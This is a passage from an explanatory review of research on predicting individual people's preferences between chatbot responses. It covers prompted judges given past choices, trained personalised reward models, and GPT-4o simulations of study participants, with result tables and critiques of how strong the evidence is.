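Retrieved examples barely helped on PRISM and did not help on Arena, where a single example lowered the judges' accuracy by almost five points. Text summaries of the person's preferences did better on PRISM, at 57% to 58%, but mostly lowered accuracy on Arena.

These results reverse the order that Ryan and colleagues found, in which examples helped and descriptions didn't. The two papers used the same data split and, in part, the same judge. The difference may come partly from how the examples were chosen. *EpiPersona* retrieved those most similar to the new conversation, while Ryan and colleagues kept those that had improved predictions for that person.

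The prompt probably matters too. Without a history, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 56.7% of the Arena pairs in one paper and 64.2% in the other, a larger difference than any gain either paper reports from adding a history to that model's prompt. Ryan and colleagues' prompt without a history encourages the model to speculate about the unknown user, which may have lowered its accuracy. If so, some of the improvement from adding examples on Arena could come from offsetting a poor prompt.

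History also seems to be of limited use on new topics. *EpiPersona* split the test conversations by how similar they were to the person's earlier ones. With two existing persona methods, one of them SynthesizeMe, accuracy was about 18 and 14 points lower on the dissimilar conversations. A judge without a history might also be less accurate on those conversations, so the history may not account for the whole drop.

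### Adding people's reasons

If the main problem is that choices do not reveal people's reasons, researchers can ask for them. He and colleagues did this for PersonaJudge, published in July 2026. They had 32 professional annotators compare responses from a public Anthropic dataset, judging which was more helpful in one task and which was more harmless in the other. Each task had 700 conversations, with three annotators per conversation. Twenty-one annotators worked on each task, including ten who worked on both, and each made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200.

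Annotators answered A, B or "neutral" while the software logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of the responses, and why they chose their answer. A judgment took just under a minute on average, and the explanation took another four and a half to five minutes.

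The researchers then had four models from 2024 and 2025 predict the verdicts: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier. They varied the number of past judgments in the prompt (one, two, four or eight) and the information included with each. Across the four models, this made 64 settings. The table averages over models and, in the last four rows, also over the number of past judgments. Random guessing would score 33%.

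| Content of the prompt | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Past verdicts | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Past verdicts and logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Past verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Past verdicts, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Spoken reasons helped on both tasks, although the improvement over verdicts alone was statistically significant only for helpfulness. He and colleagues think reasons help because they put a person's criteria into words, the form a language model can use most easily.

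Logs lowered accuracy whether or not the prompt contained reasons. The judge received them as a long sequence of events with coordinates and timestamps, and inferring a preference from that seems very hard. He et al. note that a summary might work better, such as how long the annotator spent on each response or how often they reread it.

#### How large is the gain?

Across all 64 settings, examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. This setting reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples.

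The gains from this setting are probably overstated, because the researchers recommended it based on its results on the same test items. Each gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.046 and p = 0.008), but with 64 settings, a few would look good by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, only three settings were significantly better than the unpersonalised judge on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness. They also drew the examples only once for each annotator and setting, so some of the variation may come from which examples were drawn.

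Gains on harmlessness were also very uneven across annotators. Averaged over all settings, accuracy rose for 10 of the 21 annotators and fell for 11. One annotator's average rose from 12% to 53%, which alone accounts for about two points of the 2.8-point gain.

This annotator almost certainly answered "neutral" most of the time. Without examples, the models chose "neutral" on only 1% to 2% of harmlessness items, while the annotators chose it on 44%. For an annotator who usually answers "neutral", examples can help a lot just by getting the judge to use that option.

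#### Does it matter whose examples they are?

He and colleagues tested this by giving the judge another annotator's examples and changing nothing else. The judge was more accurate with the right person's examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness (47.7% against 45.0%, with the difference calculated before rounding) and by 4.4 points on helpfulness (51.5% against 47.1%). Accuracy was higher with the right person's examples for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of the 21 on helpfulness.

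This is the study's best evidence that the judge learns something about individuals. Examples from someone else seem to have worked no better than no examples, so the improvement did not come just from showing the judge how the task works. In the step that predicts whether the person has a preference, the researchers made about half the examples neutral, so with two or more examples the judge could not have relied on how often the person answers "neutral".

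There is a minor exception on helpfulness. Two annotators had given only a few neutral answers, so the researchers skipped the step for neutral answers and had the judge choose between A and B for them. The procedure therefore used information about these two annotators, which may account for some of the 4.4 points.

He and colleagues also scored the judge on deviation items, where the annotator's verdict differed from the majority's. These made up 20% of judgments on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. The judge predicted the annotator's verdict on 36.7% of the harmlessness deviations and 36.0% of the helpfulness deviations. They argue that this accuracy must come from information about the individual, because a judge that always predicts the majority would get every deviation item wrong. But a judge that guesses at random among the three verdicts would get about 33% right.

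Two other measures look more favourable. The judge departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator also did. When both departed from the majority, the judge picked the annotator's verdict 62% to 63% of the time, while guessing between the two remaining verdicts would match it 50% of the time.

However, an unpersonalised judge might show the same patterns, since annotators differ most when the two responses are close in quality. If two annotators answer "neutral" and the third prefers A, A is probably slightly better, and a judge that knows nothing about the third annotator would tend to pick it too. Without the unpersonalised judge's results on the same items, these measures add little to the test with swapped examples.

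#### Comparison with each person's usual answer

PersonaJudge was about as accurate as always predicting a person's most frequent verdict. Its average accuracy over all settings was 1.9 points lower than this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither result was a statistically significant improvement.

Balancing the examples may be one reason. It prevents the judge from simply copying the most common verdict, but it also hides how often the person gives each one. Someone who is neutral on 80% of items looks the same in the prompt as someone who is neutral on 20%. The baseline uses only these frequencies, so combining it with the judge might well improve on both.

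The recommended setting beat the baseline by about eight points on harmlessness and nine on helpfulness. But the researchers chose that setting for its high scores, so testing whether the advantage is real would require a new set of judgments.

### Who is hard to predict

PersonaJudge's average accuracy varied by annotator, from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. It was less accurate for people who often answered "neutral", especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between an annotator's neutral rate and the judge's accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness.

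The difficulty lies partly with the judge. Even with examples, the models answered "neutral" on only 10% to 20% of items, and they identified 36% of the annotators' neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness. He and colleagues suggest that annotators may answer "neutral" because they find both responses good, find both bad, or cannot decide. The label does not distinguish between these reasons.

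People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for neutral answers, although the helpfulness result then fell just short of significance. A judge that relies mainly on general taste would produce this pattern. People with unusual tastes are also those who would benefit most from a personalised judge.

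Being hard to predict does not seem to be a fixed trait. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the judge's accuracy for a person on one task was almost unrelated to its accuracy on the other (a correlation of 0.18), although people who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (0.73). Both figures are rough because they come from only ten people, but they give developers little reason to assume that a judge that predicts someone well on one kind of question will do so on another.

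### How many examples help, and what they convey

In PersonaJudge, accuracy increased with the number of examples up to about four, then levelled off. The table covers the 84% of judgments for which the researchers could also test another annotator's examples.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness, own (%) | Harmlessness, someone else's (%) | Helpfulness, own (%) | Helpfulness, someone else's (%) |
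|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

On harmlessness, one example from the right person was no better than one from somebody else, but the advantage grew to about four points with four or eight examples. He et al. take this growth as a sign of real personalisation. On helpfulness, however, the advantage was four points with one example and barely changed with more.

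PersonaJudge draws one set of examples to predict whether a person has a preference and another to predict which response they prefer, so the setting with eight examples may use up to 16 different judgments from each person. Collecting 16 judgments with spoken reasons, at five and a half to six minutes each, would take about an hour and a half per person.

*P-GenRM*, which tested a model trained for this task on Arena, also reports a plateau after three or four past choices. The model's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

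Ryan and colleagues found no such plateau on Arena. With Llama 3.3 70B, SynthesizeMe gained about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, from 2 up to 15, and five were enough to beat the judge without a history. However, they tested each number of choices only on people who had made at least that many, so the results for 15 come from a smaller and more active group than the results for 2. Those people may have been easier to predict.

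On PRISM, more choices did not bring a similar improvement. Ryan and colleagues think this is because PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, so additional choices mostly come from the same few conversations. An Arena user's 15 choices may cover 15 subjects. If this explanation is right, a developer who can ask a user for only a few comparisons should spread them over different topics.

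A single example seems unhelpful because the judge cannot infer from it which features matter to the person. Several choices on different subjects rule out some possible explanations, and a spoken reason can rule them out directly.

Past choices also seem to provide different information from people's stated wishes. In a preliminary test on 15% of PRISM, *P-GenRM* reports that o3 was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the person. Accuracy rose to 64.0% when o3 first inferred a persona from the person's history, and to 64.2% when it was given their written wishes for an AI instead. Combining both with the person's ratings of what mattered in their choices gave 66.2%, more than any of the three alone.

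## Judges trained on many people's preferences

A prompted judge has to infer from a handful of choices both how people's tastes differ and what one person's tastes are. A model trained on many people's choices can learn the common differences in advance. If its training data include many people who consistently pick short responses and many who consistently pick long ones, two or three choices may be enough to show which group a new person resembles. Recommender systems use the same idea to suggest films to someone who has rated only a few.

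Training also teaches a model what people in general like. In the experiments so far, learning these general preferences accounts for most, and perhaps all, of the improvement over prompted judges.

### From a pooled reward to a personal one

A pooled reward model learns from everyone's choices without any information about who made them. It gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

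L = −mean of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). If the preferred response leads by 1, the model gave the actual choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the probability was 27%, and the loss is 1.31.

A personalised reward model adds a representation z_u of the user u:

L = −mean of log σ( r(x, y⁺, z_u) − r(x, y⁻, z_u) )

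The representation has to affect how the model compares the responses. If it only raised every score for a generous rater, the increase would cancel out in the subtraction. Many methods therefore calculate several scores for each response and give each user a different set of weights:

r_u(x, y) = w₁·φ₁(x, y) + w₂·φ₂(x, y) + …

Suppose φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards detail. A short response scores 2 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, and a long one scores 0 and 2. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a 77% chance of choosing the short response, while a user with the opposite weights has a 23% chance. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of user would predict 50% for everyone.

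### Three ways to represent a person

Ryan and colleagues tested three existing methods that build the representation from a person's past choices.

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) summarises a person's past choices in a latent vector, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. A language model first converts each past pair into numbers, and a smaller network combines the pairs into a mean and a variance for each entry of the vector. The mean is the best guess about the person, and the variance measures the uncertainty of that guess. During training, the reward model receives vectors drawn at random from this distribution, which makes it less likely to rely on details that a few choices cannot establish. At test time, it receives the mean instead.

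PAL, short for Pluralistic Alignment Framework, describes each person as a mixture of prototype users. The model learns the prototypes from the data and gives each person non-negative weights on them that add up to 1, such as 0.7 on one prototype and 0.3 on another. A person's reward is the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, so if every prototype prefers one response to another, the model predicts that everyone does. Ryan and colleagues used two prototypes, so their version placed everyone on a line between two tastes.

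Group Preference Optimization (GPO) predicts a person's verdict directly from their past choices, without compressing them into a fixed description. A language model converts each past comparison into numbers. A small separate transformer takes these numbers, the person's verdicts and a new comparison, and predicts the verdict on the new one. Its attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each example. GPO originally predicted how groups answer survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to pairs of responses.

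### Results on PersonalRewardBench

The pooled reward model in Ryan and colleagues' comparison was far more accurate than all three personalised ones.

| Accuracy (%) | PRISM, Llama 8B | PRISM, Llama 70B | Arena, Llama 8B | Arena, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no history | 52.8 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompted judge, best result with history | 55.2 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| GPO | 56.5 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
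| VPL | 58.2 | – | 54.9 | – |
| PAL | 54.2 | – | 56.7 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 64.3 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Pooled reward model with inferred personas | 63.1 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 |

Ryan and colleagues lacked the hardware to run VPL and PAL with the 70B model. *P-GenRM* later ran them with a similar Llama model, and GPO, VPL and PAL scored between 57.8% and 59.7% on both datasets.

Adding the personas that SynthesizeMe infers from past choices changed the pooled model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction. The margins of error are about 1.7 points on PRISM and 5.3 on Arena, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

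The pooled model learned from much more data than the personalised models, so the table does not show that personalisation is useless. It needs no history for each person, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered datasets, with 43,532 training examples from PRISM and 23,025 from Arena. These included the test users' earlier choices, without identifying who made them. The filtered training set has 6,369 pairs from PRISM and only 305 from Arena, according to *EpiPersona*, which uses the same split. The Arena pairs come from 23 people, hardly enough to learn how tastes vary.

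The benchmark also favours trained models over prompted ones. Its last filter keeps prompted judges close to 50% accuracy but does not limit reward models trained on human choices in the same way, because none took part in the filtering. The gap between trained and prompted judges may well be smaller on ordinary conversations.

### P-GenRM

Most reward models output only a score. *P-GenRM* (February 2026) trained Llama models to write out an evaluation first, much as a prompted judge does. A verdict involves these steps:

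1. The judge reads the new request, the two responses and three of the person's past choices. It can also use the person's written wishes for an AI if these are available.
2. It writes a persona suited to the situation and a list of criteria with weights.
3. It scores both responses against the criteria, and the response with the higher total wins.
4. Optionally, it repeats the evaluation and averages the scores, or adds scores based on the preferences of similar people.

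The judge's criteria change with the request. In one published example, the judge evaluated music recommendations for a user mainly on whether they were specific and correct. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the judge allotted 15 of 100 points to exploring several viewpoints.

To find similar people, the researchers grouped users' preference descriptions into 50 clusters and adjusted the cluster centres to fit the users' choices. The judge assigns a new person to the nearest cluster and picks the most similar users within it. The final score is the sum of two averages, one based on the person's own history and the other on those users' preferences.

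#### Training

Training had three stages. The researchers first had OpenAI's o3 write evaluations, filtered them, and trained the Llama model to imitate those that passed. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own evaluations. It earned 1 point for scoring the person's preferred response higher and up to half a point for covering the person's stated preferences, as judged by another language model. In the last stage, the researchers gradually increased the share of difficult pairs and rewarded only correct verdicts.

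| Accuracy of the 8B judge (%) | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| After imitating o3 | 57.1 | 66.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| After training on difficult pairs | 65.3 | 72.7 |

Without the reward for covering stated preferences, reinforcement learning still reached 62.7% on PRISM and 70.2% on Arena. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct verdicts. That reward teaches a judge to use anything that predicts the correct verdict, including general taste.

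#### Does it beat a pooled model?

The finished 8B judge was 2.1 points more accurate on PRISM than the paper's pooled reward model of the same size, and 5.5 points more accurate on Arena. With 70B models, the judge led by 2.8 points on PRISM and 2.3 on Arena. The PRISM leads are more than twice their standard error, so they are probably real, while the Arena leads are less certain. This is the strongest result for a personalised model on the benchmark, and the judge achieved it even though the pooled model was trained on the larger, unfiltered data.

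But personal information isn't the only difference between the two models. The personalised judge also learned from o3's evaluations, and it reasons before giving a verdict. Either difference could improve its predictions of general taste. A fair baseline would be the same judge, trained the same way but without any information about the person.

The results for averaging come closer to testing whether the person's own history matters.

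| Evaluations averaged by the 8B judge | PRISM (%) | Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 based on the person's own history | 65.3 | 72.7 |
| 32 based on their own history | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 based on their own history, 8 on similar people | 68.1 | 75.9 |
| 16 based on their own history, 16 on similar people | 64.6 | 72.6 |
| 8 based on similar people only | 57.7 | 66.9 |

Using only similar people's preferences lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on PRISM and 5.8 on Arena, even with eight evaluations instead of one. The judge's predictions clearly depend on whose preferences it receives. However, accuracy also fell below the pooled model's 63.3% and 67.2%, so an unsuitable history may have made the judge less accurate. We cannot tell from this comparison how accurate the judge would be with no history.

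Data from similar people added little beyond the person's own history. Most of the gain from extra evaluations came from repetition itself, which reduces random variation and might help an unpersonalised judge just as much.

The judge also needs enough history. On Arena, versions trained with only one or two past choices per person were less accurate than the pooled model. A developer would do better to use the pooled model for a new user who has made only one or two choices.

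#### New users

*P-GenRM* tested how well its judge transfers to new users on LaMP-QA, with three past interactions for each person. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, two of which had also written answers, scored all the answers against the askers' criteria. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of the six models with each judge's ranking. Their 8B judge averaged a rank correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training.

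This lead is tiny. With six items and no ties, a rank correlation can change only in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057, and the 8B judge was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. The reference ranking also came from language models, so the test does not directly measure which answers the askers would have preferred.

### EpiPersona

*EpiPersona* (March 2026) tries to separate a person's lasting preferences from what they wanted in a particular conversation. Someone may pick a brief answer because they always like brevity or because they were in a hurry that day, and only the lasting preference helps predict their next choice.

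The method turns each past choice into a list of numbers, using a language model prompted to look for the lasting preference behind it. It then replaces this list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, which has 256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Arena. Because everyone shares the codebook, people with similar tastes tend to get the same entries, and details specific to one conversation should be lost. Finally, the method combines the person's entries with the new conversation.

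One version, EpiPersona-A, writes a description of what the person probably wants in that conversation and passes it to a prompted judge. It learned to write these descriptions from examples that Qwen3-235B had written with access to people's actual choices. The other version, EpiPersona-B, outputs a reward directly.

Two large models used as judges reached 59.4% and 59.2% accuracy on PRISM when given the written descriptions, about three points more than without a history. The descriptions beat the best untrained summaries of people's preferences by 1.9 points for one judge and 0.8 for the other. On Arena, the gains over no history were 1.7 and 0.8 points, with margins of error of about four points.

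Removing the codebook lowered accuracy on PRISM by 1.8 points, and removing the step that looks for a lasting preference lowered it by 1.4. Both drops are small given that each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The method's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar topics. When a conversation was unlike the person's earlier ones, accuracy fell by 4 points, far less than with SynthesizeMe.

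The version that outputs a reward can be compared more directly with a pooled model. All test users were new to the models, and *EpiPersona* appears to have trained its pooled baseline on the same small, filtered split.

| Accuracy (%) | PRISM, Llama 3B | PRISM, Llama 8B | Arena, Llama 3B | Arena, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, filtered data | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| EpiPersona-B | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
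| Pooled, unfiltered data (Ryan and colleagues) | 61.7 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 68.3 |

EpiPersona-B beat the pooled model trained on little data, although only the gain with the 3B model on PRISM is clearly larger than the margins of error. It did worse than the pooled model trained on unfiltered data in all four comparisons. On Arena, the additional data improved a pooled model by 14 to 17 points, about twice the largest gain from personalisation. A developer who can either add a personal component or collect more choices from all users should probably collect the choices first.

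The same experiment also tested the approach from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a model to adapt to a new person after a few examples. It scored 57.1% on PRISM with the 8B model, the same as the pooled baseline.

### Simulated users and people's own writing

Personalised reward models look much better when the users are simulated. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that keep learning at test time, used three benchmarks of constructed or simulated users. In one, PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models. Methods that represent people as weighted combinations of rewards suit these users because the users were built that way, but real people's tastes may not fit that structure.

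In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested their method, VRF, on simulated and real people. VRF estimates each person's weights and how uncertain those estimates are, and gives uncertain predictions less influence in training. They compared it with a pooled model, VPL, PAL and LoRe. LoRe learns a few shared rewards and weights for each user. All the methods used the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The table gives the average accuracy for people in the training data and for new people.

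| Accuracy (%) | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries, 150 training pairs per person | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VRF beat the pooled model by 4.9 points on simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.7 points on real people. The other personalised methods gained less than a point on real people or did worse than the pooled model. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model. The gain evidently required more than information about the user, and some of it may come from a training method that is less affected by noisy choices.

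Some methods learn from people's writing instead of their choices. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a person's past texts and write a checklist for judging new ones. They rewarded the model when the person's own text satisfied the checklist better than machine-written imitations did. For Amazon reviews, 93.1% of people's own texts met every item on their checklist, compared with 90.5% of the most convincing imitations. The gap was 7.8 points for Reddit posts and 1.8 for news headlines.

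These texts come from real people, but nobody in this test chose between responses. A checklist that can be used to identify someone's writing may still predict poorly what they want from a chatbot. For example, people who write in short, careless sentences do not necessarily want answers in the same style.

### Removing the personal part of a trained model

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the value of personal information more directly. Their November 2026 study split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation:

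w_u = w̄ + δ_u

After training, the researchers could set every δ_u, the personal part, to zero and measure the change in accuracy. The model and the training data stayed the same, so any loss had to come from removing that part.

The experiments used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. The Community Alignment sample had 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each, ten times as many as the median PRISM participant has in PersonalRewardBench. On this sample, the trained model was 3.0 points more accurate than an existing reward model, which scored 64.0%. Removing the personal part of the trained model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Personalization also showed no benefit for people with at least 250 pairs, but there were only 37 of them. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of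 another participant chosen at random.

Adaptation did not improve accuracy for new people. Eldagla and colleagues trained the shared part on 140 people, then learned a deviation from it for each of 60 new people. With five pairs per person, adaptation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with more pairs the difference shrank towards zero. For these 60 people, the shared part alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the existing reward model, almost the same gain as for people in the training data.

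The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. With 60 artificial users who often had opposite tastes, personal weights gave 91% accuracy and a single shared set gave 52%. The researchers also split PRISM participants into two groups and added opposite artificial preferences to the groups' data. Personal weights then reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for shared weights. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

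Eldagla and colleagues could have missed weaker preferences. They also used the existing reward model's fixed numerical descriptions of responses. That model was trained to score general quality, so its descriptions may leave out details that matter only to some people. *P-GenRM* and *EpiPersona* trained the language model itself, so they might pick up such details. Removing or swapping the personal information in those models would show whether they do.

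#### A formatting error

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the public code for LoRe. The code stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, so rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation and was right about 98% of the time. When both kinds of response had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published results.

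A test with another person's history would have exposed this problem, because punctuation identifies the answer equally well for any user. The 98% accuracy is also well above the limit that people's inconsistent choices probably set.

### Choosing between a trained and a prompted judge

A reward model trained on many people's pooled preferences usually predicts choices like those in its training data better than a prompted model does. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 8B trained this way reached 64.3% accuracy on PRISM, while no prompted model exceeded 59%, with or without a history. Only o3 came close, with the more elaborate prompt from *P-GenRM*. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a history roughly matched the trained 8B model, but it may have been trained on the public Arena data.

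Pooled models do not always transfer well to other people and tasks. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the general taste learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it predicted choices less accurately than the existing reward model they had started from. A developer with no choices from their own users would therefore have reason to start with a prompted judge and train a pooled model after collecting enough choices.

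## Replacing study participants with persona-conditioned judges

Developers often want to know which of several assistants people would prefer without recruiting anyone to try them. Simulated evaluations are already routine in personalisation research. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from a major 2025 conference. Of these, 18 used datasets of synthetic users, 17 used language-model judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

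PRISM-X, published in May 2026, ran the same experiment with people and with GPT-4o playing those people. GPT-4o ranked the assistants in roughly the same overall order as the participants did, but it predicted individual participants' rankings poorly.

### What the participants preferred

Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each compared four assistants without knowing which was which:

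- The **base model** was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta had released it.
- The **pooled model** was the same Llama, fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The **personalised model** was fine-tuned on the same choices, but it also learned a numerical code for each participant, which the program placed in front of their messages.
- The **prompted model** was an ordinary Llama (8B or 70B) with a text about the participant in its instructions. The text contained either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of the participant's PRISM record.

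Participants completed four trials, each on a different subject: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they sent the same opening message to all four assistants and picked the best response. They then continued a separate conversation with each assistant, for at least two minutes in total. Finally, they ranked the four conversations, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each assistant.

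| Assistant | Picked after the first response | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but only slightly preferred the personalised model to the pooled one. The difference between the personalised and pooled models was statistically significant in the ratings (1.46 points), but not in the final rankings (p = 0.31) or, after correction for multiple comparisons, in the opening choices (p = 0.054). As with the trained judges, most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like.

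### Two ways to simulate a participant

For the simulation, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of their own values, and written wishes for an AI system, but not their past choices. Participants wrote the wishes in 2023, but 92% agreed in 2025 that their wishes still reflected their preferences, so outdated personas are unlikely to explain much of the results that follow.

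In one condition, called Sim-Judgement, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the assistants. This is the easier task because the conversations already exist and include the participant's own replies. A "thanks, that helps" or an irritated correction can reveal what the person thought of an assistant.

In the other condition, Sim-Dynamic, GPT-4o received only the subject of the trial. It held new conversations with all four assistants, with as many turns as the participant had taken, and then ranked the assistants. This is closer to how a developer would use a simulation, because a new assistant has no human transcripts yet.

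### Accuracy for individuals

The researchers compared the simulated and human rankings in 1,855 trials from 497 participants, excluding trials in which an assistant failed to respond properly. The table also shows Kendall's tau converted into the share of assistant pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

| Ranking compared with the participant's | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Favourite identified |
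|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after new conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o did better than chance in both conditions but far worse than the human baseline in the last row. That baseline compares a participant's ratings with their explicit ranking from the same session, so it does not show whether the person would give the same answer next week.

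The baseline is especially hard to match with new conversations, because the participant rated and ranked the same four transcripts, whereas GPT-4o ranked the assistants after talking to them about something else. An assistant can be helpful in one conversation and tiresome in the next, so a participant who repeated the trial on a new subject might also pick a different favourite. PRISM-X does not report how often that happens, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better simulator could close.

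Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue the conversations by itself. Accuracy stayed about the same: tau was roughly 0.1, and GPT-4o identified the favourite in about 32% of trials. The low accuracy is therefore not mainly due to GPT-4o choosing the wrong topic.

#### Would one ranking for everyone do as well?

The study compares GPT-4o with random rankings but not with a judge that gives everyone the most popular ranking. The published results allow a rough estimate of how such a judge would do. Participants were about 1.7 times as likely to rank the personalised model first as they were the base model. The ratio was 1.6 for the pooled model and 0.8 for the prompted model. These figures imply that about 33% of first places went to the personalised model, 31% to the pooled model, 20% to the base model and 16% to the prompted model.

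Always naming the personalised model would therefore identify the favourite about 33% of the time, which matches GPT-4o's result after new conversations. If the same proportions also hold for the lower places, giving everyone the same ranking produces a tau of about 0.2. That is twice GPT-4o's tau after new conversations and about the same as its tau with the participant's transcripts. GPT-4o clearly beats this baseline only when identifying favourites from those transcripts, which it does 40.1% of the time.

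A developer could not use the baseline because it requires the results of the human study. But it implies that GPT-4o's modest accuracy need not come from information about individuals. Running GPT-4o with no persona, or with another participant's persona, would show whether it does, but the published comparisons include neither test.

### Why the overall ranking was still right

To compare overall results, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, to the human rankings and to each set of simulated ones. Each assistant gets a positive score, and its chance of coming first is its score divided by the sum of all four scores. The same rule gives the chances for second place among the remaining three, and so on.

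The simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' transcripts and at 0.98 when it held new conversations. The scores from the new conversations gave the same ranking as the human scores, but those from the participants' transcripts reversed the top two, placing the pooled model above the personalised one.

A judge can predict overall results well but individual preferences poorly, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 60% of people prefer assistant X to assistant Y, and a judge picks X for a random 60% of all the people. It matches only 52% of individual preferences (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than chance, yet it gets the overall result exactly right. A judge that guesses at random half the time and is otherwise correct would pick X 55% of the time, which understates the gap but still ranks X first.

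Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to which assistant wrote the response. If a judge systematically favours something that one assistant does more than the others, simulating more people won't remove the error. Adding more judges may not help either. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey populations, points out that models may agree because they share an error, although comparing two groups can cancel part of that error.

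In PRISM-X, people and GPT-4o both tended to prefer longer responses, to a similar degree, and this shared bias helped the simulation. The average first response was 355 characters long for the two fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. A judge that looked only at length would therefore have ranked the fine-tuned models highest, the base model third and the prompted model last, without any information about the participants.

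The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each is based on only four assistants. Two of the four were close together at the top, so any judge that placed those two above the others by about the right amount would get a high correlation.

### Small differences and personalisation

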